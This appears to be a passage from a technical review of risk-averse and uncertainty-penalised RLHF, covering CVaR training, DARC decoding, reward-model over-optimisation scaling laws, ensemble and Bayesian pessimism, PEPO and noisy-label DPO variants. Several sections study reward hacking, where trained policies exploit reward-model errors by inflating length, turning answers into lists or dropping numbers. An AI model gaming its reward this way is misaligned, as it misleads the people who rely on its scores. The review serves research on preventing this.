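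When the KL penalty is inside CVaR, the ideal policy is the same for every α. The optimal policy for ordinary RLHF, π*, makes the regularised reward g equal to β log Z for every response (1.03 in the earlier example with three responses). The worst 5% therefore average the same as the rest. No policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and β log Z is the highest possible mean. Any effect of α in practice must come from training that stops short of π*, or from a network that can't represent it.

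Applying CVaR to the raw reward and subtracting the KL penalty afterwards would avoid this. For a given threshold η, the optimal policy would then be π_ref(y) · exp(−max(η − r(y), 0)/(αβ)) / Z. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, a response one point below the threshold would become about 22,000 times less likely relative to the responses above it. Responses above the threshold would keep their relative probabilities under π_ref, whatever their rewards.

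### One model for several risk levels

A medical assistant and a story-writing tool call for different amounts of caution, and RA-RLHF needs a separate model for each. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the risk level, α, as an input. Most of its weights are the same at every risk level, but some attention weights get an adjustment blended from five learned sets. A small network converts α into the blending proportions. For Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model in the main experiments, this added 1% to the parameters and about 8% to the training time. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well.

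They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The three tasks were continuing film reviews positively, continuing text without toxicity, and answering prompts harmlessly. The table gives the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, and higher is better throughout:

| Model | Reviews, worst 20% / 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% / 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% / 80% |
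|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.52 / 0.57 | −0.460 / −0.400 | −2.83 / −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 | 8.48 / 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 0.67 / 0.90 | −0.105 / −0.083 | 8.54 / 9.19 |

The score on the worst 80% of responses is the closest of these measures to average reward. On film reviews, cautious training seems to lower this score by 0.10, since RA-RLHF scored 0.79 when trained at α = 0.1 and 0.89 when trained at α = 0.9. On the harm and toxicity tasks, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored slightly higher even on this measure, plausibly because most of the possible improvement in those tasks comes from removing bad responses.

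The film-review figures aren't reliable enough to show how much caution lowers the score. Their standard deviation across five random seeds is about 0.25, more than twice the apparent reduction. They are also inconsistent. For the model trained at 0.9, the worst 40% of responses averaged 0.49 and the worst 60% averaged 0.69. The responses between those two cutoffs would have to average 1.09, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. The discrepancy might have arisen because a fresh sample was scored for each risk level.

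The evidence that one model can replace several is stronger. The risk-conditioned model nearly matched RA-RLHF models trained for the exact risk level tested, and comparisons by a separate AI judge, Gemma 4, broadly supported this. The judge chose the specialised models in 52 to 56% of comparisons on harmlessness, and chose the two about equally often on the other tasks.

There is no accepted rule for choosing α. Liu and colleagues note that studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1, but the lowest level in their own training was 0.1. If one response in a thousand is catastrophic, such responses make up only 1% of the worst tenth, so even training at α = 0.1 concentrates mostly on milder failures.

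### Choosing a less disputed response

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and choose more carefully among its responses. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this at decoding time, when the model generates its answer. Like best-of-N sampling, DARC starts from several candidate responses, but it ranks them by the same exponential utility that Dorka used for QRM, which penalises responses on which people disagree. The most successful version, DARC-ε, shortlists every candidate whose value is within ε of the best and picks the one people disagree on least.

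Even a developer who cares only about the average has a reason to avoid disputed responses. The error in an average of n ratings is proportional to their standard deviation divided by √n. If the ratings of one response have a standard deviation of 2 and those of another 0.5, the first needs 16 times as many ratings for an equally precise average. When each response has only a few ratings, the one with the highest average is often a disputed response whose ratings happened to be higher than its true average.

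Few systems can collect human ratings while a user waits, so DARC also has an automatic substitute. It rewrites each candidate several times in the same style, scores every version with a reward model, and treats the spread of scores as a sign of disagreement. With up to 16 rewrites, this step added only about 3% to the response time, because generating the candidates takes far longer.

A reward model's sensitivity to wording is correlated with disagreement between people, though the two are distinct. The rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the largest spread in reward across rewrites, compared with 20 expected by chance. Zou and colleagues recommend using the spread to screen for disputed responses, but don't claim that it measures how much people disagree.

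They tested DARC with human raters, using one group's ratings to select responses and another group's to evaluate them. The last column gives the average rating over the worst tenth of prompts:

| Method | Average rating | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| rDPO, highest average score | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
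| rDPO with DARC-ε | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

The improvement in the average from 7.56 to 8.08 is surprising, because a rule that gives up some average score to avoid disputes shouldn't beat one that maximises it. The scores used for selection must have predicted the second group's views poorly, and low disagreement must have carried extra information about quality. Most of the gain came from disputed prompts. It was 1.04 points on the most disputed fifth of prompts and 0.13 on the least disputed fifth, where 80% of comparisons were ties.

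The results for rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, look more like a normal trade-off. DARC-ε raised the worst tenth by 0.4 points and barely changed the average. In automatic tests without rDPO, it slightly lowered the average reward-model score, for example from 4.52 to 4.38 with Llama on AlpacaEval 2.

### Why the tail needs more samples

A sample of 100 responses contains only about five from the worst 5%, and the rarest failures may not appear at all. The risky policy produces a −28 response 1% of the time, so 37% of 100-response samples would contain none.

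With α = 0.05, the formula for CVaR multiplies the average shortfall, and any sampling error in it, by 20. If the threshold for the risky policy is fixed at 2, the error in CVaR is exactly 20 times the error in the mean. A sample of 1,000 responses would typically give a mean within 0.1 of the truth but a CVaR that is off by about 2. A developer would need 400 times as many responses to estimate CVaR as precisely as the mean.

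Training makes this harder because each update uses only a few responses per prompt. With eight responses and α = 0.1, 43% of prompts would have no response from the worst tenth. Liu and colleagues' threshold network can help because it uses many prompts to learn where the tail begins, but it can't supply examples of failures that the policy hasn't yet produced.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao et al., 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that learns to steer sampling towards low-reward responses and then trains the policy to make them less likely. Zhao and colleagues report a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs than with standard reinforcement learning.

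### Bad responses with good scores

All of these methods identify bad responses by their low scores. Suppose the risky policy's −28 response is dangerous medical advice, written so confidently that the reward model gives it a 2. The measured CVaR at 5% is then −2, although the true value is −8. Training could raise the measured CVaR to 2, the highest possible value, by eliminating the −3 responses without removing the dangerous advice. It could even shift all the probability from the −3 responses to the dangerous one, which would leave the measured CVaR at 2 but lower the true CVaR to −28.

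Lowering α doesn't help when the reward model wrongly gives a bad response a high score, because it only puts more weight on the lowest measured scores. If the model instead gives a good response a very low score, the error does more damage in tail training than in ordinary training, because the response falls in the tail, where each point of error counts 1/α times as much.

DARC can reduce the risk by combining several reward models and giving more weight to the lowest scores, but only if at least one model detects the problem. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the mismatch between human and machine scores by calibrating a model's outputs against human ratings, with a statistical guarantee that covers CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. The raters still have to encounter the failures. If 1% of responses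 are dangerous, people must rate about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

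## Penalising rewards the model is unsure of

Pessimism lowers the reward of any response whose score is uncertain, so the policy gains little by producing it. This can guard against bad responses that the reward model scores highly, which training on the worst-scoring responses can't remove. The uncertainty here is epistemic: it comes from limited knowledge of the reward, not from disagreement between people.

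### Over-optimisation

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 3 points above average has an expected true reward only 1.5 points above average, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors. The policy still improves as its score rises, but only half as fast as the score. With real reward models, the true reward often starts to fall past some point while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

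Measuring this with human raters would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

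d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early, since policies trained with and without it had the same gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

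The amount of preference data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. The reasoning behind the first limit is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their model the data carry no information about any others. The policy can't do better than the best of those 2M, and the maximum of 2M draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies twice the KL divergence but raises the attainable gain by only 41%. Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, so the assumption is crude. The formula still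 explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

A KL penalty penalises every departure from the reference policy, including real improvements. Penalising only the uncertain departures requires an estimate of uncertainty, most commonly taken from disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer.

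Running five full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, in which one network feeds three output layers. In PPO training, this design reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one output layer. The final layer of a reward model computes the score θ·z, where z is the list of numbers by which the network represents the prompt and response, and θ is a list of learned weights. Ordinary training finds the single best θ. The Bayesian version keeps a distribution over θ, because other values would explain the preference data almost as well. The Laplace approximation takes this distribution to be normal, centred on the best θ, and narrow in the directions where the training loss rises steeply. The standard deviation of the score is then

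u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* uses, H is the sum of (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ over all training pairs, plus a constant on the diagonal.

Suppose z has only two entries, one for length and one for the amount of code, and the constant is 1. In each of 100 training pairs, the two responses differ by 1 in length and contain the same amount of code. The diagonal of H is then 101 for length and 1 for code. A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of about 0.1. One with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the training pairs give no information about how the amount of code affects the reward.

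Developers can add this to a reward model they have already trained. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does so for an output layer with about 512 weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier Bayesian reward models that reduced over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling.

Knowing the uncertainty makes training more cautious only if that uncertainty is used to lower the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that averaging over the whole distribution of θ gives the same training update as using the best θ, because the score is linear in θ.

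### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward. If eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| Rule | Reward for this response |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Minimum | −1 |
| Mean − λ · variance, with λ = 0.5 | 0.28 |

One model's very high score still raises the mean, so the mean isn't really pessimistic. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the response, but it depends on only one score. It also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, because otherwise a model whose scores all happened to be low would always supply the minimum.

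To test the rules, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. They also ran it with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not.

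In PPO training, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The variance between the reward models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 while the policy maximised the mean, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the models disagreed. Under the variance rule, it grew by about 20%. Most of the benefit came with four or five models, and a wide range of values for λ worked.

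### One formula for all three rules

Coste and colleagues chose λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it, and obtain all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward r of a response as a random quantity with distribution p, which could simply be the ten scores with equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a price of β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

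r̃ = minimum over Q of [ (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

The solution follows the same steps as the derivation of the optimal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice of Q is p(r) · exp(−r/β), rescaled to sum to one, and substituting it back leaves only the term with the rescaling constant:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p.

When β is very large, any departure from p costs the adversary too much, and r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, departures are almost free. The adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the moment generating function gives E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and so

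r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For the ten scores and β = 1, the average of exp(−r) is 0.8 · e⁻¹ + 0.2 · e = 0.838, and minus its logarithm is 0.18. The normal formula gives 0.6 − 0.64/2 = 0.28. Other values of β give:

| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effective reward | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Normal formula | 0.57 | 0.28 | −2.6 |

At β = 0.1, the adversary puts practically all the weight on the two dissenting models and pays 0.1 · log 5 = 0.16 for it, so the exact value is −1 + 0.16. The normal formula gives −2.6, far below the score of any model in the ensemble. For these ten scores that happens whenever β is under 0.2, a range that includes the usual DPO setting of 0.1. (The variance of 0.64 comes from dividing by ten. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of models, which would give −3.0.)

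Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the exact one is very sensitive to the lowest few scores. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Neither formula can account for low scores that no model in the ensemble gives. If a fifth of the reward models that training could produce would score a response −1, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of including none of them.

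The mathematics allows optimism as well as pessimism. Reversing both minus signs gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean and equals 0.81 for the ten scores at β = 1. Hahami and colleagues derive this optimistic version from a standard Bayesian interpretation of KL-regularised training, with no adversary. The argument for pessimism therefore has to come from over-optimisation, where training leads the policy to exploit the reward model's errors much as an adversary would.

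The formula works for any distribution p. If p describes how people's judgements vary, the formula becomes another form of Dorka's exponential utility and penalises disagreement between people instead of ignorance.

Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation without training experiments, and their value for λ is far from those that have worked. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in PPO runs with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. This may be partly because β controls both how close the policy stays to the reference policy and how pessimistic the method is. Hahami and colleagues accept that a different value could be used for each purpose, but λ would then be a free parameter again.

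### How good are the estimates?

Any pessimistic rule depends on the quality of its uncertainty estimates, which *RewardUQ* compares for four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust every layer of the language model
- a DPO-trained model run 20 times with random parts of its final representation switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout
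- a Bayesian last layer on a frozen language model.

The researchers trained these on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork models, which are versions of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million pairs to predict preferences.

Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

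Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods that use a frozen language model did much better when they started from a Skywork model, and fell behind the other two when they started from general-purpose Qwen. Most earlier work used general-purpose models, so its uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they needed to be. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but the gains in the main score diminished, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

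Calibration was similar across methods. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, the predicted chance of a preference differed from the actual frequency by less than 0.1 on average, and the actual frequency fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01 on average. The second figure is easy to achieve with wide bounds, since no frequency can fall outside an interval from 0 to 1. The ensemble of small networks had much larger bound errors with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

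*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better estimates lead to better policies, and RewardBench contains only ready-made responses.

### A KL penalty that depends on variance

Banerjee and colleagues, whose ten reward models disagreed about the Superman answer, put the uncertainty into the KL penalty. Their version of PPO maximises the average of

r(y) − σ²(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where σ²(y) is the variance of the reward estimate. The policy can move freely towards responses on which the reward models agree and has to stay near the reference policy elsewhere. In their toy problem with three responses, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting point from 39% to 0.15%.

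They give the optimal policy as π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(βσ²(y))), rescaled to sum to one, so it divides the reward by the variance instead of subtracting a penalty. This can't be exactly right when the variance differs between responses. Adding 5 to every reward shouldn't affect the best policy, but it changes the result of this formula. The correct solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (r(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1 )

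with the constant c chosen for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one.

In their main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with their version. They used the ensemble of ten for rewards and a larger, separate reward model for evaluation. The average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.31 and 0.34. Their version reduced the variance across trained policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the estimated risk of doing worse than the reference policy from 29% to 5%.

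The risk also fell in six comparisons with two other language models, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the worst. In these comparisons, AI judges gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value, with a wider range if people would disagree about it. The ranges therefore represent aleatoric uncertainty, so only the GPT-2 experiment tests a penalty for ignorance.

A stronger KL penalty overall could explain some of the improvement. A range 30 points wide has a variance of 75, which makes the penalty 75 times as strong as in the ordinary PPO runs. A comparison with ordinary PPO at the same average penalty strength would show how much of the improvement comes from penalising uncertain responses more heavily.

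### Pessimism in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model whose uncertainty a developer could measure, and training treats its implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as exact. The loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses' implicit rewards widens, whether the preferred response won its only comparison or 100 out of 100, although the evidence is far stronger in the second case.

DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, follow Gao's formula for reinforcement learning. Smaller models, and those held closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length.

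An ensemble of DPO policies can supply the missing uncertainty estimate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call their method PEPO. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss, using LoRA adapters to save memory. Every policy has its own implicit reward, and PEPO takes the lowest for each response. Apart from a correction that gives the policies a common zero point, putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy yields

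π_out(y) = (lowest probability that any of the policies gives y) / Z

because π_ref cancels. Suppose two policies give three responses the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.6, 0.3. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 after rescaling. Averaging the two policies would have given the first response 0.4, even though only one of them favours it.

Z is intractable here too, but PEPO can sample without it. It draws a response from one policy, then keeps it with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. In the example, this keeps 40% of draws. Greater disagreement between the policies would mean more rejections and slower answers. A faster approximation takes the lowest probability across the policies for each token during generation.

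Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and used AlpacaEval 2 to compare each trained model with its starting model. The win rate of ordinary DPO rose for a few epochs and then dropped substantially, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble had two or three members. The table gives win rates in per cent at each method's best epoch. The rivals are χ²PO, which regularises DPO more strongly, and DPO with an added supervised loss:

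| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO, token by token | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χ²PO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 69.7 | 72.4 |

The theoretical guarantees for both rival methods hold only if the policy that wrote the training responses is at least roughly known. UltraFeedback's responses came from many models, including GPT-4, so those guarantees don't apply. PEPO's guarantee doesn't require knowing the policy, but Barla and colleagues prove it only for a finite list of prompts and responses, each with its own separate value. That setting is very different from a neural network.

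PEPO has to run every policy in the ensemble to generate an answer. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it can only be the last stage of training. With 7-billion-parameter models, performance eventually fell as the ensemble grew, because each policy learned from less data.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Each reward model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging ten models cuts the variance of the individual parts to a tenth, if they are independent, but does not reduce the shared part. The spread of scores measures only the individual parts. If a response's true reward is −1 and all ten models score it 1, the variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum and the entropic formula all return 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version, in which the policy trained on a growing ensemble converges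 to the optimal policy for the ensemble's average reward, including any bias in it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of their error reward models share. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs differed by about a percentage point. But two reward models from different pre-training runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same pre-training run agreed more, including in giving high scores to responses that models from other runs scored lower. Most ensembles, such as Coste's, are built from a single pre-trained model and so understate the uncertainty.

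Ensembles did better when their reward models came from different pre-training runs. For summaries chosen by best-of-N, the win rate over the starting model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pre-training run and 90% with an ensemble from five. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference. The plain mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse than the other rules.

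Even these more varied ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking during reinforcement learning:

- Answers from a helpful assistant turned into lists about half the time, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles than Eisenstein and colleagues, perhaps because their data were labelled by a gold reward model rather than by people. Human preference data contain weak tendencies, such as a slight preference for copied text, that every reward model in an ensemble can learn and extend too far. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles are known to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

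A Bayesian last layer might flag responses unlike any in the training data, provided the network represents them differently. It would help less with the lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists, so a single list isn't unusual. Only how often the policy writes them is new, and a penalty computed separately for each response can't detect that.

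## What wrong preference labels do to direct preference optimisation

An ensemble of reward models cannot detect mistakes that all its members learned from the same wrong labels. DPO is even more vulnerable to wrong labels because it trains the policy directly on them. Several DPO variants are designed to limit the damage, and some work only if the proportion of wrong labels is known in advance.

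### How many labels are wrong?

Researchers often estimate that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. This range comes from a 2024 paper on preference noise by Gao, Alon and Metzler, and it matches how often annotators disagree, since two people comparing the same responses typically agree 60–80% of the time.

The share of careless errors is probably much lower. If two annotators each make a mistake with probability ε, independently of one another, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, disagreement of 20–40% would imply a flip rate of only 11–28%. And most disagreements aren't mistakes. Zhang and colleagues traced more than 75% of those they read to other causes. If a quarter of all disagreements came from mistakes, the flip rate would be about 3–5%. (Annotators who share a bias can also agree on the wrong answer, which agreement rates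 don't reveal.)

Other estimates of how many labels are wrong come from comparing the labels with the outputs of reward models. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite an estimate of 25–30% for HH-RLHF, from a 2024 study that used a vote among reward models to find suspect labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback. In both cases, the reward models may be wrong instead of the labels, or the two may reflect different preferences.

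Because nobody knows how many of a dataset's labels are wrong, most experiments treat them all as correct and reverse a known share. The share of wrong labels is then higher than the share reversed. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are already wrong, reversing 20% at random makes 35% wrong, and reversing 40% makes 45% wrong.

### What random flips do to DPO's target

If 90% of people prefer one response to another, and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the expected share of labels favouring the first response is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

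DPO learns from the gap m between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss is lowest when m equals the log-odds of the recorded preference, log(p/(1 − p)). The flipped labels therefore reduce the target for m from 2.20 to 1.05. The target difference between the two responses' log(π/π_ref) is then 1.05/β instead of the correct 2.20/β.

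| Flip rate ε | Target m, true preference 0.9 | Target m, true preference 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The target keeps the right sign as long as ε is below 0.5, so with unlimited data, DPO would still learn which response people prefer. It would learn much less about how strong the preference is, because flipped labels shrink the target most when the preference is strong.

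Flips also break the Bradley–Terry assumption, even if people's true preferences satisfy it. Take three responses with rewards of 0, 2 and 4. Without flips, the two smaller gaps of 2 add up to the larger gap of 4. With ε = 0.2, the target gaps become 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no set of three scores can produce them. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with the curl, which here is 0.99 + 0.99 − 1.32, or about 0.65. They prove that a larger model can't remove the error this mismatch causes.

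### Overfitting to a single label

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded preference probability is 1. DPO's target is the log-odds of that probability, which are infinite, so DPO never reaches it. If the label is wrong, DPO keeps suppressing the better response.

In practice, the network can't easily fit each label separately, because training stops after an epoch or two and the weights are shared across pairs. Correct labels are the majority, and they dominate early in training. Wrong labels matter more later, once the model ranks most of the correctly labelled pairs properly and has little left to learn from them.

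IPO, from Azar and colleagues, gives the gap a finite target. Its loss for one pair is

(m − ½)²

so the policy has no reason to push m past one half. If many people label the same pair and a share p of them prefer the first response, the best m is p − ½. For a true preference of 0.9 that is 0.4, and with ε = 0.2 it is 0.24. Random flips multiply every target by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as training on clean labels with a larger β. The ordering of responses survives intact, and the mismatch among three responses doesn't get any worse. But IPO has no way of recognising a wrong label, and a reversed pair still pulls the policy towards a gap of ½ in the wrong direction.

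### When plain DPO copes

Im and Li analysed how well DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) generalise after a limited number of training steps. They assume that the model represents prompts as points on a sphere, in two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate ε gets near 0.5. If they are more diffuse, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Relative to clean data, this factor is about 3 at 20% flips, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

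This was tested by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements that either fit or contradict a particular behaviour, with 0 to 50% of the preference labels flipped. The model tolerated higher flip rates before its accuracy fell for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. On both behaviours, an instruction-tuned version of the model was more robust and a 3-billion-parameter model was less robust. A developer could measure the distance between the groups before training to judge whether plain DPO is likely to be enough. The tests measure only whether the model picks the right side of a clear-cut choice, which is much easier than writing a good answer.

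### Three corrections to the loss

Write L₊ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded, −log σ(m), and L₋ for the loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−m).

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, which means treating each label as probably rather than certainly right:

(1 − ε)L₊ + εL₋

For a single label and ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest at m = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the policy stops there instead of increasing m without limit. This prevents overfitting but does not recover the true preference. If many labels record a preference of 0.74, smoothing treats it as 0.64 and lowers the target for m from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the correct value of 2.20.

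Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024 to remove the bias itself. Its loss is

[(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] / (1 − 2ε)

This works because the two L₋ terms cancel when the loss is averaged over correct and reversed labels. If a label is correct with probability 1 − ε, the average is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L₊/(1 − 2ε), which equals L₊, the loss on a correct label.

The drawback of rDPO is instability. With ε = 0.2, the weights on L₊ and L₋ are 1.33 and −0.33. At ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2, at 0.49 they are 25.5 and −24.5, and at 0.5 the formula divides by zero. Large weights of opposite sign cancel only on average, so the result depends increasingly on which labels happened to flip. On a single label, rDPO's loss has no minimum because −εL₋ falls without limit as m grows, so rDPO can overfit more severely than DPO.

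rDPO also needs the right value of ε. It treats a recorded preference of p as a true preference of (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For p = 0.74, the correct ε of 0.2 gives 0.9. An estimate of 0.1 gives 0.8, which is too cautious, and an estimate of 0.3 gives 1.1, which isn't a probability and makes the target infinite. The labels can't settle which value is right, because an honest split of 74 to 26 looks the same as a 90% preference with flips. Mistaking disagreement for error can erase it altogether. If 30% of people really do prefer the other response, rDPO with ε = 0.3 will train the policy as if everyone agreed.

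Dr. DPO, published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, doesn't need ε. It replaces the average loss over a batch with

−β′ log( average of exp(−L₊/β′) )

where β′ is a separate setting. The formula is the same as the one for pessimistic rewards, but applied to losses it has a trusting effect, because it gives most weight to the pairs with the lowest loss. With β′ = 1, each pair's weight is proportional to σ(m), the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded label. A pair that the policy strongly disputes counts for little. That helps if the label is wrong, but it also discounts correct labels from which the policy has most to learn.

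The methods differ most clearly in how hard they push m upwards at different stages. The table gives this push, the negative of the loss's slope, for one pair, with ε = 0.2 for cDPO and rDPO. The Dr. DPO values are for β′ = 1 and an average σ(m) of one half across the batch.

| Method | Preferred response behind by 2 | Level | Ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| IPO | 5.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
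| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
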